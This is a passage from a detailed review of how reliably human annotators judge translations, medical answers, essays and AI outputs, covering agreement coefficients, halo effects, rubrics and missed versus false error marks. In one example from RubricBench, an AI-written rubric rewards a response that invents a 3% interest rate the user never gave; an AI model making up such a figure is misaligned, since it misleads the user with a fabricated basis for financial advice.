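| 2 | 55.4 s | 1.3 | 19.0 | 14.1 | 17.5 |
| 3 | 53.7 s | 1.5 | 17.0 | 10.5 | 18.7 |
| 4 | 59.3 s | 1.6 | 19.0 | 8.4 | 16.5 |

*Contrastive ESA* recommends showing annotators three translations at once, which cut the time by 31% and the gap between annotators by 15%. Self-consistency did not improve with three and was clearly worse with two.

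The 15% is less impressive next to the last column. With three translations on screen, the gap between the best and worst systems' average scores also shrank, by 17%. Annotators' scores moved closer together, but the differences between systems shrank too, which is the same compressed-scale problem that came up with clause verdicts. The rankings were also hardly more stable. When the researchers recalculated the ranking from random parts of the data, its average Kendall correlation with the full ranking was 0.80 for one translation at a time and 0.81 for three, so the main gain for ranking systems was speed.

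Annotators were faster partly because they marked fewer errors. The time per marked error fell by only 13%, from 40.5 to 35.3 seconds. The missing marks may have been false alarms or real errors that annotators overlooked, and the experiment had no answer key to check them against.

A separate, smaller test showed annotators one translation at a time and compared the original ESA with the new version, which has a more clearly defined scale and a more detailed tutorial. The new version reduced the gap between annotators from 15.9 to 13.4 points, so agreement improved without a side-by-side view. The drop was nearly as large as with three translations at once, although the translators and systems were different. Annotators using the new version also marked more errors (3.5 per segment, up from 2.8) and took longer (167.3 seconds per segment, up from 151.0).

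### Why a second output might help

The simplest mechanism is shared reading. An annotator who judges three translations on one screen reads the source once for all three. If reading takes r seconds per segment and judging each translation takes j, the time per translation with k on screen is

r/k + j

The times for one and two translations give r = 44.8 and j = 33.0. The formula then predicts 47.9 seconds for three translations and 44.2 for four, but the actual times were 53.7 and 59.3. Keeping track of more translations evidently takes time too. When the researchers asked annotators how many they could handle at once, the answers ranged from two to four.

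Seeing outputs side by side can also help by showing where they differ. If one translation says "Tuesday" and the other wrongly says "Thursday", the annotator has a reason to check the source, but a mistake that both share is as easy to miss as before. Bansal and colleagues saw something like this in annotators' explanations. In one case, people who rated two answers separately explained why each was good, while those who compared them called the losing answer "a bit unnatural" beside the other. Song and colleagues reviewed 50 Chinese–English segments and found many accuracy errors that translators had marked when they saw translations side by side but not when they saw only one.

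Still, the counts in *Contrastive ESA* show that seeing translations side by side doesn't always lead annotators to mark more errors. AI evaluators behave similarly. In *Beyond Prompts* (2026), three language models ranked translations as well or better when they saw two at once, but they didn't locate errors more accurately overall. A larger share of the errors they marked were real, but they also missed more real errors. This is weak evidence about people, but it is a reason not to assume that better rankings come from better error marks.

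A second output may also give annotators a common standard. The painting experts needed one, because their ratings differed widely even though each could consult reference paintings for every level. Their average ratings ranged from 2.30 to 3.65 out of 5, and their share of 1s and 5s ranged from 10% to 81%, though some of this may reflect the different categories they judged. Picking the better of two paintings avoids differences in how experts use the rating scale. However, a second output doesn't guarantee agreement on errors. In the small study *Context-Aware Monolingual Human Evaluation of Machine Translation* (2025), evaluators' error counts varied widely whether they saw one translation or two.

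Developers can get part of this benefit without putting two outputs on the screen. Riley and colleagues simulated repeated evaluations from existing MQM data. In some, one translator judged all the systems' translations of a document, one at a time, while in others they assigned translations without this grouping. They then measured the share of repeats that preserved the direction of every significant difference between systems. For English–German, giving all versions to the same translator roughly doubled that share, because a harsh translator then penalized every system. Song and colleagues and *Contrastive ESA* both held this grouping constant, so their results reflect what the shared screen adds beyond it.

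### Position and neighboring outputs

An output's score could also depend on where it appears and what appears next to it. *Contrastive ESA* shuffled the order and found very little difference between scores at different positions. In *Beyond Prompts*, reversing the order had no significant effect on the AI evaluators.

*Contrastive ESA* then compared scores for the same system on screens with different neighbors. More similar neighbors barely changed the score (about −0.2 points on average). Stronger neighbors lowered it by about half a point, and by up to 1.4 points in one version of the analysis. That is small beside the 18.7 points between the best and worst systems, but several systems that were adjacent in the ranking differed by a point or less. Choosing neighbors at random spreads this penalty across systems, but a developer who always shows a new model beside the same strong rival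 would consistently lower the new model's score.

Annotators also gave closer scores to translations on the same screen. When they saw three translations at once, scores differed by an average of 12.9 points within a screen and 17.8 between screens, compared with 22.2 when they saw one at a time. *Contrastive ESA* presents this as better calibration, but annotators may also have been reluctant to give neighboring translations very different scores.

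## Which qualities can be judged one at a time

Novikova and colleagues' crowd workers agreed more on informativeness, and less on naturalness, than on overall quality, so a narrower question evidently suits some qualities better than others. Bologna and colleagues theorize that sentence-by-sentence labels should help with correctness, because an annotator can usually check whether a sentence is true without looking far beyond it. Relevance is harder to judge this way because it depends on how the whole answer fits the question, and a missing warning is harder still because there is no sentence to label.

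### Sentences and whole answers in medicine

In one study, physicians judged answers to 100 questions that patients had sent to a health app. Each question had three answers, one each from a physician, GPT-4 and Llama 3.1. Three of the study's six physicians judged each answer, both as a whole and by rating up to six randomly chosen sentences, each highlighted within the full answer. They alternated between the two tasks and later saw the same answers again in the other format. In both tasks, they rated on a five-point scale whether the text fitted current medical knowledge, addressed the question and communicated risks.

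The table gives Randolph's kappa. For the last column, Bologna and colleagues combined each physician's sentence ratings into a yes or no for the whole answer.

| Quality | Whole answers | Single sentences | Sentences combined |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 | 0.29 |
| Communicates risks | 0.24 | 0.43 | 0.27 |

One question shows why relevance might be hard to judge sentence by sentence. A patient asked whether Accutane, an acne drug, is like an antibiotic and whether it would affect a baby if she got pregnant. The physician's answer includes a sentence explaining that the drug is for severe acne. That is easy to verify, but its relevance is debatable because she hadn't asked what the drug treats, though it helps explain why it isn't an antibiotic. A physician judging the whole answer can avoid this problem because other sentences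 answer her directly. The definition of relevance added to the difficulty because it included addressing all the patient's concerns, which a single sentence can rarely do when she has asked two things.

### The combining rule and the coefficient

Bologna and colleagues counted an answer as incorrect if any sentence was incorrect, as relevant if any sentence was relevant, and as communicating risks if any sentence was about a risk. Under rules like these, two physicians can agree on five sentences out of six and still reach opposite judgments of the whole answer.

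The rule for risks also changed what the label meant. The definition for whole answers included detailing all potential consequences, which is much harder than mentioning one. The physician-written answers scored 0.03 out of 1 for risks when judged whole and 0.29 when judged by sentence. The kappas of 0.24 and 0.27 therefore measure agreement on two rather different questions.

For correctness, the choice of coefficient matters more. With two categories, a Randolph's kappa of 0.88 means that physicians matched on 94% of answers. But nearly every answer passed, with average scores in the sentence task of 0.98 for GPT-4, 0.93 for Llama and 0.99 for the physicians. If these are averages of individual verdicts, two people guessing in those proportions would match about 93.6% of the time, and a kappa that corrects for this would be only about 0.07. If they are majority verdicts, it could be as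 high as 0.5. The same calculation for whole answers gives between 0.2 and 0.5, depending on how neutral ratings entered the averages. A different coefficient could therefore eliminate or even reverse the advantage of sentence-level labels for correctness.

The physicians rarely disagreed about whether a sentence was correct, but they found so few incorrect sentences that the data can't show whether they would find the same ones.

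This study gives better evidence that splitting up an answer lowers agreement on relevance than that it raises agreement on correctness. Physicians agreed on about 64% of the combined relevance verdicts, while guessing in the observed proportions would give about 60% agreement. The resulting kappa of roughly 0.1 is still below the 0.2 to 0.5 for whole answers.

Judging sentence by sentence may still have measured correctness better. When annotators judged whole answers, the physician-written ones scored only 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 and 0.93 for the two models. The physician-written answers scored 0.99 when judged by sentence. A team of doctors had curated them, so the lower score is suspicious. They were also the shortest, and Bologna and colleagues suggest that annotators marked them down on correctness because they said less. But a short answer can mislead even when each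 sentence in it is true, so some of the penalty may have been fair.

Each physician also judged six answers again at the end of the study. They repeated 97.2% of their correctness verdicts on whole answers (35 out of 36) but only 86.4% on sentences. Self-agreement on relevance was also lower for sentences (63.9%) than for whole answers (86.1%), but on risks it was higher for sentences (66.7% versus 47.2%). Six answers are too few to make these figures reliable. On the correctness of sentences, for instance, the physicians appeared to agree with one another (about 93%) more often than with their own earlier verdicts.

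### Three sentences instead of six

The physicians took an average of 459.8 seconds per answer on the sentence task and 239.3 seconds on the whole-answer task. At their pay of $25 an hour, each answer cost about $3.19 on the sentence task and $1.66 on the whole-answer task. They also found the sentence task harder and were no more confident in its results.

Bologna and colleagues then recalculated the scores from random sets of three sentences per answer. These correlated at more than 0.8 with the scores from all six sentences. Annotators' scores were still closer together than on whole answers for correctness and risks, but slightly further apart for relevance. The researchers recommend judging three sentences, which costs about as much as judging the whole answer.

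Highlighting three sentences instead of six would take more than half of the 459.8 seconds, because a physician still has to read the question and the answer. If that reading takes a minute, three sentences would take about 260 seconds, which is still close to the whole-answer time. As with Krishna and colleagues' sampled clauses, the bigger loss is in finding rare errors. If one of eight sentences is dangerous, it will be highlighted only 37.5% of the time with three highlights, compared with 75% with six. Highlighting three may be enough to compare the average quality of two systems, but it is a poor safety check.

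### Five ratings of a whole answer

The attribute ratings in HelpSteer2 narrow the question but still cover the whole answer. About 1,000 annotators gave them, and Wang and colleagues reported weighted kappa at three stages:

| Attribute | At first | After improvements | Final data | Standard deviation of scores | Typical gap between annotators |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Helpfulness | 0.465 | 0.706 | 0.791 | 1.27 | 0.82 points |
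| Correctness | 0.472 | 0.715 | 0.793 | 1.27 | 0.82 |
| Coherence | 0.169 | 0.387 | 0.428 | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| Complexity | 0.293 | 0.416 | 0.427 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| Verbosity | 0.342 | 0.536 | 0.548 | 0.76 | 0.72 |

The last column is an estimate from the two before it. If annotators use the scale alike, the mean squared gap expected by chance is twice the variance of the scores, and (1 − kappa) is the share of it that remains. For coherence this gives

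√((1 − 0.428) × 2 × 0.65²) ≈ 0.69

Annotators' scores were slightly closer together for coherence than for helpfulness, yet the kappa for coherence is only a little more than half the kappa for helpfulness. If the published standard deviations are of scores averaged over three annotators, the gap between annotators is about 0.9 points for all five qualities, and still no larger for coherence than for helpfulness. The kappas differ mainly because helpfulness scores varied a lot and coherence scores hardly varied.

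The coherence labels are less useful than the others. Most answers get nearly full marks, so a typical gap of 0.7 points is large, and one annotator's score is weak evidence of which of two answers is more coherent. But the low kappa doesn't show that coherence is too vague for annotators to apply. To test that, researchers would need a set of answers that includes plenty of incoherent ones.

### Better instructions or fewer disagreements

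Agreement on every attribute rose from stage to stage, but only some of the improvement came from better judgment. Between the first two stages, Wang and colleagues clarified the guidelines, for instance on whether coherence covers earlier turns. Their vendor also removed annotators who often disagreed with others. When the first three annotators differed by more than two points on helpfulness, two more people rated the answer, and only the three closest ratings stayed in the data. The published figures don't separate the effects of these changes.

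Keeping only the closest ratings can make even random ratings agree. If five people answer a yes/no question by tossing coins, at least three must give the same answer, so the three closest ratings will always agree perfectly. The effect is weaker on a five-point scale, and it applied only to answers rated by five people, which were about one in five given the average of 3.41 annotators per answer. But those answers had the largest disagreements, which count most in a quadratic-weighted kappa.

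To produce the final data, Wang and colleagues removed the roughly 10% of samples on which annotators still differed by more than two points on helpfulness. This raised kappa for helpfulness by 0.085 without anyone re-rating a sample.

Such filtering may well be sensible for training data, where a disputed label might do more harm than good. However, a developer who gives new annotators the final guidelines shouldn't expect 0.791. They would probably get more than the initial 0.465, but these figures don't show how much more.

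### Halo effects

A halo effect occurs when an annotator's overall impression of an output influences their scores for separate qualities. In HelpSteer2, correctness correlated at 0.943 with helpfulness, which is suspiciously high. Suppose that correctness and helpfulness were really the same quality, and that an annotator's errors in scoring one were unrelated to their errors in scoring the other. If single ratings have a reliability of 0.79 (the kappa), the average of three has a reliability of

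3 × 0.79 / (1 + 2 × 0.79) ≈ 0.92

The two averages would then correlate at 0.92 at most. The actual correlation is higher, so annotators who scored an answer too high on correctness probably also tended to score it too high on helpfulness. This evidence is only suggestive, because the margin is small and kappa only approximates reliability. If the published correlation is between single ratings, the maximum is 0.79 and the evidence is much stronger.

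The last round of filtering also suggests that annotators disagreed about correctness and helpfulness on the same answers. When Wang and colleagues removed answers because of disagreement about helpfulness, kappa rose by 0.085 for helpfulness and 0.078 for correctness, but by only about 0.01 for complexity and verbosity.

Correctness and helpfulness scores can move together even when annotators judge each quality separately. An annotator who wrongly believes that an answer gives a false date should mark it down for both. Wang and colleagues think that because nearly all the answers were coherent, their helpfulness depended mostly on whether they were correct. Annotators also didn't give every attribute the same score, since verbosity correlated at only 0.06 with helpfulness. Whatever the cause, the correctness score adds little information to the helpfulness score.

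Asking different people about each quality would help to separate these explanations. Novikova and colleagues came close when they put their three questions in separate tasks, and agreement on overall quality was far higher than with a single task. AI judges can have a similar problem. In *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o answer yes/no questions about whether a response followed its instructions. Its answers correlated with human ones at 0.46 when each question came in a separate request, but at 0.17 when the questions came together, because it then strongly favored yes. On essays the difference was smaller and sometimes reversed.

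### Single criteria and their total

Rubrics combine many narrow judgments, so researchers can compare agreement on the parts with agreement on the total. Baumartz, Mehler and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles*, analyzed 631 German student answers to four economics and four medical tasks. Two to five trained annotators had scored each answer, mostly with yes/no criteria. The table summarizes their Krippendorff's alphas:

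| Task | Number of criteria | Median alpha of the criteria | Alpha of the total | Criteria with a higher alpha than the total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nudges to save energy | 7 | 0.31 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Pilot strike | 6 | 0.35 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Startup location | 7 | 0.37 | 0.58 | 1 |
| Wind park | 7 | 0.49 | 0.71 | 1 |
| Breathing problems | 16 | 0.68 | 0.72 | 7 |
| Declining vision | 12 | 0.35 | 0.57 | 1 |
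| Spider bite | 20 | 0.71 | 0.71 | 10 |
| Ear infection | 20 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 7 |

Only 28 of the 95 criteria had higher annotator agreement than the total score for their task. Baumartz and colleagues take this to mean that annotators agree more on a holistic assessment than on its parts, although no annotator made a holistic assessment. The total is the average of the criterion scores, so disagreements on separate criteria partly cancel out. Also, if an annotator decided that a student hadn't made a serious attempt, every other criterion automatically got the lowest score, which raised agreement on the totals for very poor answers.

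Averaging grades across annotators makes them more reliable, as averaging across criteria does. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (2026), alpha was 0.571 for one annotator's grade, while a panel's average grade had a reliability of 0.802.

A reliable total score is little help to a student who wants to know what was wrong with the essay. The most reliable criteria were often about specific content. In the task on breathing problems, three of the criteria on acute care had alphas between 0.86 and 0.97. Coherence, which annotators have to judge from the whole text, had an average alpha of 0.43 and was less reliable than the total score in all eight tasks. These results fit the theory about local evidence, but others don't. Whether an answer reaches a clear conclusion seems like a local question, but alpha for that criterion ranged from 0.04 to 0.54. One annotator's unusual standard seems to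 explain the lowest figure.

A fairer comparison needs real holistic scores. Huynh and colleagues used a dataset in which three experts rated how well AI outputs followed instructions, once on a scale from 1 to 5 and once by answering yes or no for each requirement. Kendall's correlation between the two sets of scores was only about 0.53. Leaving ties aside, the two methods ranked about three in four pairs of outputs in the same order. The percentage of yeses treats every requirement as equally important, so an output that meets four trivial requirements and fails the main one still gets 80%. When scoring from 1 to 5, the experts could give more weight to the main requirement.

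For essays, Huynh and colleagues used a stricter rule, counting one essay as better than another only if it was at least as good on every criterion and better on at least one. This avoids choosing weights but makes the result very sensitive to small errors. Suppose one essay is better on all four criteria, and an annotator ranks the two correctly on each criterion 85% of the time, independently and without ties. The rule will give the correct result only 52% of the time (0.85⁴), and nearly all the other cases will be undecided. The criterion scores and holistic scores still correlated at 0.59 to 0.68, even though different people gave them and the two rubrics covered slightly different things.

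### Yes or no, or a scale

Most rubric criteria are yes/no questions, and some researchers also prefer these to scales for judging AI-generated video. *VideoWeaver* (2026) gives the usual reason, that people are more reliable at telling whether the sound obviously fails to match the picture than at rating how bad the mismatch is. This is plausible, but *VideoWeaver* doesn't compare the two formats. Its three annotators gave identical yes/no labels in 67% of cases, so two of them matched about 78% of the time on average.

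Agreement on yes/no labels can also be high because most items get the same label. In *CodingVBench* (2026), annotators matched on 92% to 96% of their verdicts on whether a video made with code fulfilled the request. But 96.2% of those videos passed, and two annotators who passed videos at random at that rate would agree 93% of the time.

*EmoTrace-Bench* (2026) provides evidence that degrees are harder to judge. Fleiss's kappa was 0.65 for the emotion a video was meant to express and 0.50 for its intensity. Breaking the judgment of emotion into parts didn't improve agreement, as kappa was 0.60 for ten separate cues. Scales can still work well with enough training. In *VideoScore2* (2025), annotators who had practiced on examples and had a checklist for each quality scored videos from 1 to 5, with alphas between 0.78 and 0.92 in two trials of 30 videos. None of these figures is conclusive,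 because the videos, questions and training all differed.

### What an answer leaves out

Some annotators have agreed well about missing content, although it should be the hardest thing to judge in pieces and the physicians agreed poorly about risks. Wu and colleagues' annotators reached a kappa of about 0.60 on whether an answer lacked information. In *Re-FRAME the Meeting Summarization SCOPE* (2025), ratings of whole meeting summaries had an alpha of 0.811 for completeness, almost as high as the 0.839 for factuality.

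It probably matters whether annotators know what the material should contain. Liu and colleagues' annotators had a list of facts and only had to look for each one, so a missing fact was as easy to record as a present one. *LabInstruct* (2026) uses a checklist of required steps for videos of laboratory procedures. Annotators answer no if a step is clearly missing and can choose "unjudgeable" if they can't tell from the video. Bologna and colleagues suggest a similar checklist of risks for medical answers.

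In the ear-infection task from the essay data, seven of the nine criteria about naming complications had alphas between 0.61 and 0.91. The criterion for mentioning at least one plausible sign of complications had an alpha of 0.03. Annotators were unanimous on 90% of the answers for that criterion, so skew accounts for some of the difference, but they also had to decide for themselves what counted as plausible.

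Skewed labels make it hard to tell how reliably annotators judge completeness. In *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences*, annotators called an answer complete in only 11.8% of cases. Kappa was 0.41, while Gwet's AC1, which depends less on how common each label is, was 0.85. Both coefficients are consistent with raw agreement of about 88%.

### Rubrics that miss the point

A checklist makes omissions easier to judge because its writer has already made the difficult decision about what an output should include. If the writer forgets something important, annotators may agree on every criterion and still choose the worse output. The lawyers' rubrics in the study by Yang and colleagues may have failed partly for this reason, since most of the criteria they examined covered only completeness.

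Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *RubricBench*, tested what happens when the rubric changes and the outputs don't. They collected pairs of answers that were hard to judge, often because the worse answer was longer or better formatted. Experts wrote yes/no criteria from the user's request alone, without seeing the answers. Google's Gemini model also wrote rubrics. Two annotators then judged 100 of the pairs with each kind of rubric:

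| Judge | Accuracy with human-written rubrics | Accuracy with Gemini's rubrics |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People | 92% | 61% |
| Gemini | 83% | 54% |

With Gemini's rubrics, people did only a little better than guessing. One case shows how this can happen. A user asked what the savings would be on 120,000 over 30 years but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric required the model to recognize that the rate was missing and ask for it. The AI-written rubric checked the calculation, so a response with a made-up rate of 3% passed and a response asking for the rate failed. Zhang and colleagues tested five methods of generating rubrics with AI and found that the models recovered between 26% and 54% of the criteria in the human versions.

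Annotators who followed a bad rubric may have seen that asking for the rate was better and still applied the criteria they had been given. Zhang and colleagues also didn't have people judge the pairs without a rubric, so we can't tell whether Gemini's rubrics made people's judgments worse or just failed to improve them.

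## Missed errors, false errors and differences of opinion

When two annotators mark different parts of an answer, they may disagree about what counts as an error, or each may have overlooked what the other saw. Suppose three people check the answer about the Moon landing, which wrongly gives the mission as Apollo 12. Ana marks "Apollo 12". Ben marks only "July 1969", because he misremembers the year. Chloe marks only "Collins stayed in orbit", because the user hadn't asked about Collins. Their marks don't overlap, so F1 is zero for any two of them, but they might resolve most of these differences by talking briefly.

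Ben and Chloe each made an omission, because they missed an error they would accept if Ana pointed it out. Ben also made a false mark, because the date he marked is right. Chloe's mark reflects a difference of opinion, because Ana might find the sentence about Collins useful, and checking a history of the Apollo program couldn't show that either of them is wrong.

| Kind | If a colleague raises it | If someone checks the source |
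| --- | --- | --- |
| Omission | The annotator accepts the missing mark | The error is real |
| False mark | The annotator withdraws the mark | The text is right |
| Difference of opinion | Both keep their views | The source doesn't settle it |

Annotations can also differ because two annotators marked the same error in different ways. Thomson and Reiter (2020), in *A Gold Standard Methodology for Evaluating Accuracy in Data-To-Text Systems*, imagine a basketball report that credits one player with another's points and rebounds. One annotator could mark the name and another the two numbers. Differences of opinion can arise even in tasks that look purely factual. In Thomson and Reiter's pilot tests, annotators disagreed about a sentence on a team's "frontcourt" because some people use the word for three players and others for two.

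### What translators do with a colleague's marks

In the re-annotation study by Riley and colleagues, three professional translators marked each document from scratch using MQM. One of them then revised their own marks, and the other two revised each other's. The table shows what they did, as a share of the original marks:

| | Own marks, Chinese–English | Colleague's marks, Chinese–English | Own marks, English–German | Colleague's marks, English–German |
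| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kept | 81.3% | 61.9% | 83.4% | 67.3% |
| Changed | 7.8% | 12.8% | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| Deleted | 10.9% | 25.3% | 10.2% | 20.9% |
| Added | 30.1% | 59.2% | 41.0% | 54.6% |

Translators deleted a colleague's marks at least twice as often as their own. The marks they added to their own work are the clearest evidence of missed errors, because no colleague's standards were involved. For every 100 of their own marks in Chinese–English, translators kept 89, some with changes, and added 30. Their first reading had therefore found about 75% of the errors they now recognized (89/119), compared with 69% for English–German. Translators asked to revise may feel obliged to find something new, which would make the first reading look worse than it was. But the second reading probably missed errors too.

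Translators may keep a colleague's mark without agreeing with it. To test this, Riley and colleagues planted false marks in one document per language pair. In each segment, they randomly picked one or two words that none of the three original annotators had marked and labeled them a major error. On average, translators left 12.8% of these marks unchanged in Chinese–English and 24.8% in English–German.

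A few translators were responsible for much of this. The median translator kept 8.8% of the planted marks in Chinese–English and 13.5% in English–German, but one English–German translator kept 78.8%. If all ten English–German translators took the test, that person alone accounts for about 8 of the 24.8 percentage points. Some of the planted marks may also have coincided with real errors that all three annotators had missed.

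### How much of the disagreement was omission

Omission can produce low agreement even between people who think alike. Suppose two annotators have identical standards and each independently finds a share p of the errors. Both of them find p² of the errors, so F1 is

2p² / (p + p) = p

If p is between 0.69 and 0.75, as the revisions suggest, two like-minded translators would reach an F1 of only about 0.7. Almaghout and colleagues measured 0.51 on translations from the same year's competition, when any overlap between spans counted as a match. Missed errors would then explain 0.25 to 0.31 of the 0.49 shortfall from a perfect score, or between half and two-thirds. This is probably too high, because an error that is obvious to one translator is often obvious to another, so they tend to miss the same ones.

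The deletions allow a second estimate. An F1 of 0.51 means that about 49% of marks were unmatched, and translators deleted 21% to 25% of a colleague's marks. Even if they deleted only unmatched marks, they accepted about half of them. Adjusting for the planted marks that they failed to delete lowers this share to about 40%. Missed errors therefore probably explain around half of the unmatched marks, and a mixture of false marks and different standards explains the rest. Both estimates are rough, partly because Riley and colleagues used only news texts.

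One round of revision removed little of the disagreement. The table compares two sets of marks, before and after revision on both sides:

| | Before | After |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Character F1, Chinese–English | 0.306 | 0.359 |
| Character F1, English–German | 0.324 | 0.394 |
| Agreement on ranking two translations, Chinese–English | 0.526 | 0.566 |
| Agreement on ranking two translations, English–German | 0.572 | 0.659 |

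Higher agreement after annotators see the same suggestions can be misleading. *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?* (2025), a study of video labeling, warns that it may reflect a loss of real differences between annotators. Riley and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing one translator's revised marks with marks that two other translators produced between them, so neither side had seen the other's work.

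The gain in F1 closes only 8% to 10% of the gap to perfect agreement. Missed errors could still explain much of the disagreement, because two annotators who each add errors they had missed will often add different ones. Character F1 also penalizes differences in error boundaries and severity, which a second reading may not resolve.

### Planted errors

Researchers can measure missed errors more directly by planting errors themselves. In the ESA study, Kocmi and colleagues replaced part of some translations with random words. In a sentence about postponing a meeting, for example, "again yesterday" became "squirrels tense". Each annotator saw both the intact and the corrupted version. Zouhar, Kocmi and Sachan (2024), in *AI-Assisted Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*, repeated the test with annotators who started from error marks suggested by an AI system. The suggested marks did not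 include the corrupted words.

| | ESA | MQM | ESA with AI suggestions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Annotator marked the corrupted passage | 56% | 76% | 71% |
| Corrupted version scored lower than the intact one | 86% | 78% | 76% |

ESA annotators left 44% of the errors unmarked, which is worrying because the errors were absurd. But they scored the corrupted version lower in 86% of cases, so in at least 30% of cases the score fell without a mark on the passage. Some of those drops must be chance, because people rarely give a translation the same score twice. If annotators who noticed nothing scored the corrupted version lower half the time, 72% must have noticed the error to produce the 86% (0.72 + 0.28 × 0.5). That is close to the 76% who marked it under MQM, where the score depends entirely on the marks.

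By this estimate, ESA annotators noticed about 16% of the corrupted passages without marking them. Training a model on the marks and treating unmarked text as correct would teach it to accept errors that annotators had noticed.

Annotators with AI suggestions marked more of the corrupted passages than those using plain ESA, so they weren't just approving what the system had highlighted. They also accepted fewer suggestions after seeing a corrupted passage (73%, down from 84% just before). However, the two groups were different people, so the suggestions may not explain why the first group marked more of the corrupted passages.

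Subtler errors are harder to catch, even for people with expertise and time. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI paid contractors to insert bugs into code that ChatGPT had written. Other contractors, with a median of five years' experience in Python, then reviewed the code for a median of about 50 minutes. They caught substantially fewer bugs than AI critics based on GPT-4. The critics also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that annotators had rated "flawless".

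The contractors agreed more when comparing written critiques of the code if they could see a description of the known bug. This suggests that some of their disagreement came from not knowing about the bug, though the description also told them what a good critique should mention. The miss rate is weak evidence about ordinary errors, because McAleese and colleagues had asked for bugs that an AI critic would sometimes overlook.

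Scientific peer reviewers have done no better. *A guide to performing a peer review of randomised controlled trials* describes a test in which a journal asked 607 reviewers to judge reports of medical trials containing nine planted major errors. *Keep calm and carry on*, an article on peer review, says they found an average of 2.6 to 3.0 of the nine, depending on the report. Two reviewers who each find a third of the flaws would have an F1 of about 0.33, even if they would agree about every flaw once they saw it. Some reviewers may have stopped looking for errors, or stopped reporting them, once they had found enough to reject the paper.

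### Checking marks against the facts

Thomson and Reiter asked three workers on Mechanical Turk to find factual errors in 21 computer-generated basketball reports, which they could check against real game records. In total, 418 errors were marked by at least two of the workers. For 237 of these, all three marked the error and gave it the same type. A single worker dissented on 160, and in 103 of those cases the dissenter hadn't marked an error at all. Thomson and Reiter looked at these cases and concluded that most were oversights.

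In 117 of the 418 cases, one worker missed an error that the other two marked, though sometimes as different types. We would expect this if each worker independently found about 89% of the errors. The true share is probably lower, because some errors are harder to find than others. The workers had also passed a screening test that only 4 of 18 candidates passed. We can't tell from these counts how often workers made false marks, because the counts leave out anything that only one person marked.

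Kasner, Zouhar and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs as Span Annotators*, checked for false marks. Crowdworkers had highlighted errors in AI-written weather forecasts, phone descriptions and football reports, and the researchers examined 108 of their highlights:

| Verdict | Number of highlights | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correct | 49 | 45% |
| Partially correct | 4 | 4% |
| Wrong category | 17 | 16% |
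| Incorrect | 31 | 29% |
| Undecidable | 7 | 6% |

Fewer than half the highlights were fully correct, although the crowdworkers were selected by a qualification test that only 50 of 230 candidates passed. About 65% marked a real problem, counting those in the wrong category. The models that Kasner and colleagues tested did about as well, with 49.5% of their highlights correct across this task and one on propaganda.

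These figures shouldn't be treated as a general error rate for people. If Kasner and colleagues sampled equally from each category, as they did for the models, rare categories count for more than they would in a random sample. Their verdicts are also uncertain. When seven of them annotated the same 12 texts, their average F1 was only 0.444, so some "incorrect" highlights may reflect differences of opinion about what is misleading or incoherent.

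Halo effects can also cause false marks. *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023) found that annotators wrongly penalized responses for factual errors and contradictions, apparently because of a halo effect.

Wrong entries are sometimes more common than omissions. *A behind‐the‐scenes tour of the IEDB curation process* describes experts who copy data from immunology papers into a database. Reviewers of 97 such papers found 192 problems, of which 53% were wrong entries and 39% were missing data. But the reviewers may have overlooked more of the omissions, because they could see a wrong entry on the screen but had to reread the paper to find a missing one.

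The kind of mistake affects how developers should combine marks. *Underreporting of errors in NLG output, and what to do about it* (2021) describes two options, a majority vote or keeping every error that anyone found and weeding out the false ones later. If three annotators work independently, they catch the following shares of the real errors:

| Share each annotator finds | Marked by at least two | Marked by at least one |
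| --- | --- | --- |
| 30% | 22% | 66% |
| 70% | 78% | 97% |
| 89% | 97% | Over 99% |

A majority vote removes most false marks, but if each annotator finds fewer than half the errors, the vote catches fewer errors than one annotator working alone. Checking every mark against the source takes more work but keeps errors that only one annotator found.

### Answers that annotators stand by

When no source can settle which label is right, researchers can check whether annotators still accept their own answers later. *VariErr NLI* (Weber-Genzel, Peng and colleagues, 2024) did this with 500 pairs of statements. Four annotators decided whether the first statement implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. They could choose more than one label, and they explained each choice in a sentence. At least a month later, they judged whether each explanation, including their own, made sense, without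 seeing who had written it.

Annotators approved 88.6% of their own explanations, and a majority of their colleagues approved 82.8%. One pair consisted of a statement that newspaper inserts might cost "as low as 5 or 6 cents" and a statement that they can cost as much as $5. One annotator called this a contradiction but later rejected their own explanation for the label, presumably after realizing that a lowest price doesn't rule out a higher one. Two of the three colleagues accepted the explanation, so approval by a majority doesn't prove that a label is right.

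The four annotators first gave an average of 1.76 different labels per pair. The average fell to 1.50 without the labels that annotators had given but no longer accepted, and to 1.28 with only the labels that other annotators approved. Krippendorff's alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 and then 0.69, though filtering raises agreement by itself, as in HelpSteer2. The more useful result is that pairs often kept more than one label, although Weber-Genzel and colleagues had chosen pairs known to divide people.

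*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (Chew, Eckman and colleagues, 2026) analyzed the same data. On ambiguous pairs, annotators' odds of departing from the consensus were nine times as high, but their odds of rejecting their own label were about a third lower. If departures from the consensus were mostly slips, annotators should have rejected their own labels more often on those pairs. The evidence is partly circular, because the researchers used the annotations themselves to infer which pairs were ambiguous.

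They also propose a test of whether annotators are working toward one shared truth. It models the log-odds that judge k accepts annotator i's label on item j:

log-odds = a + bᵢ + cₖ + dⱼ + eᵢₖ

Here a is a constant, b reflects how acceptable an annotator's labels are in general, c how lenient a judge is, d how easy the item is, and e how well a particular judge and annotator understand each other. If d varies most, some items are hard for everyone, and looking for one right answer is reasonable. If b and e vary most, annotators have stable habits or belong to groups that read the items differently, and a single consensus label would hide these differences.

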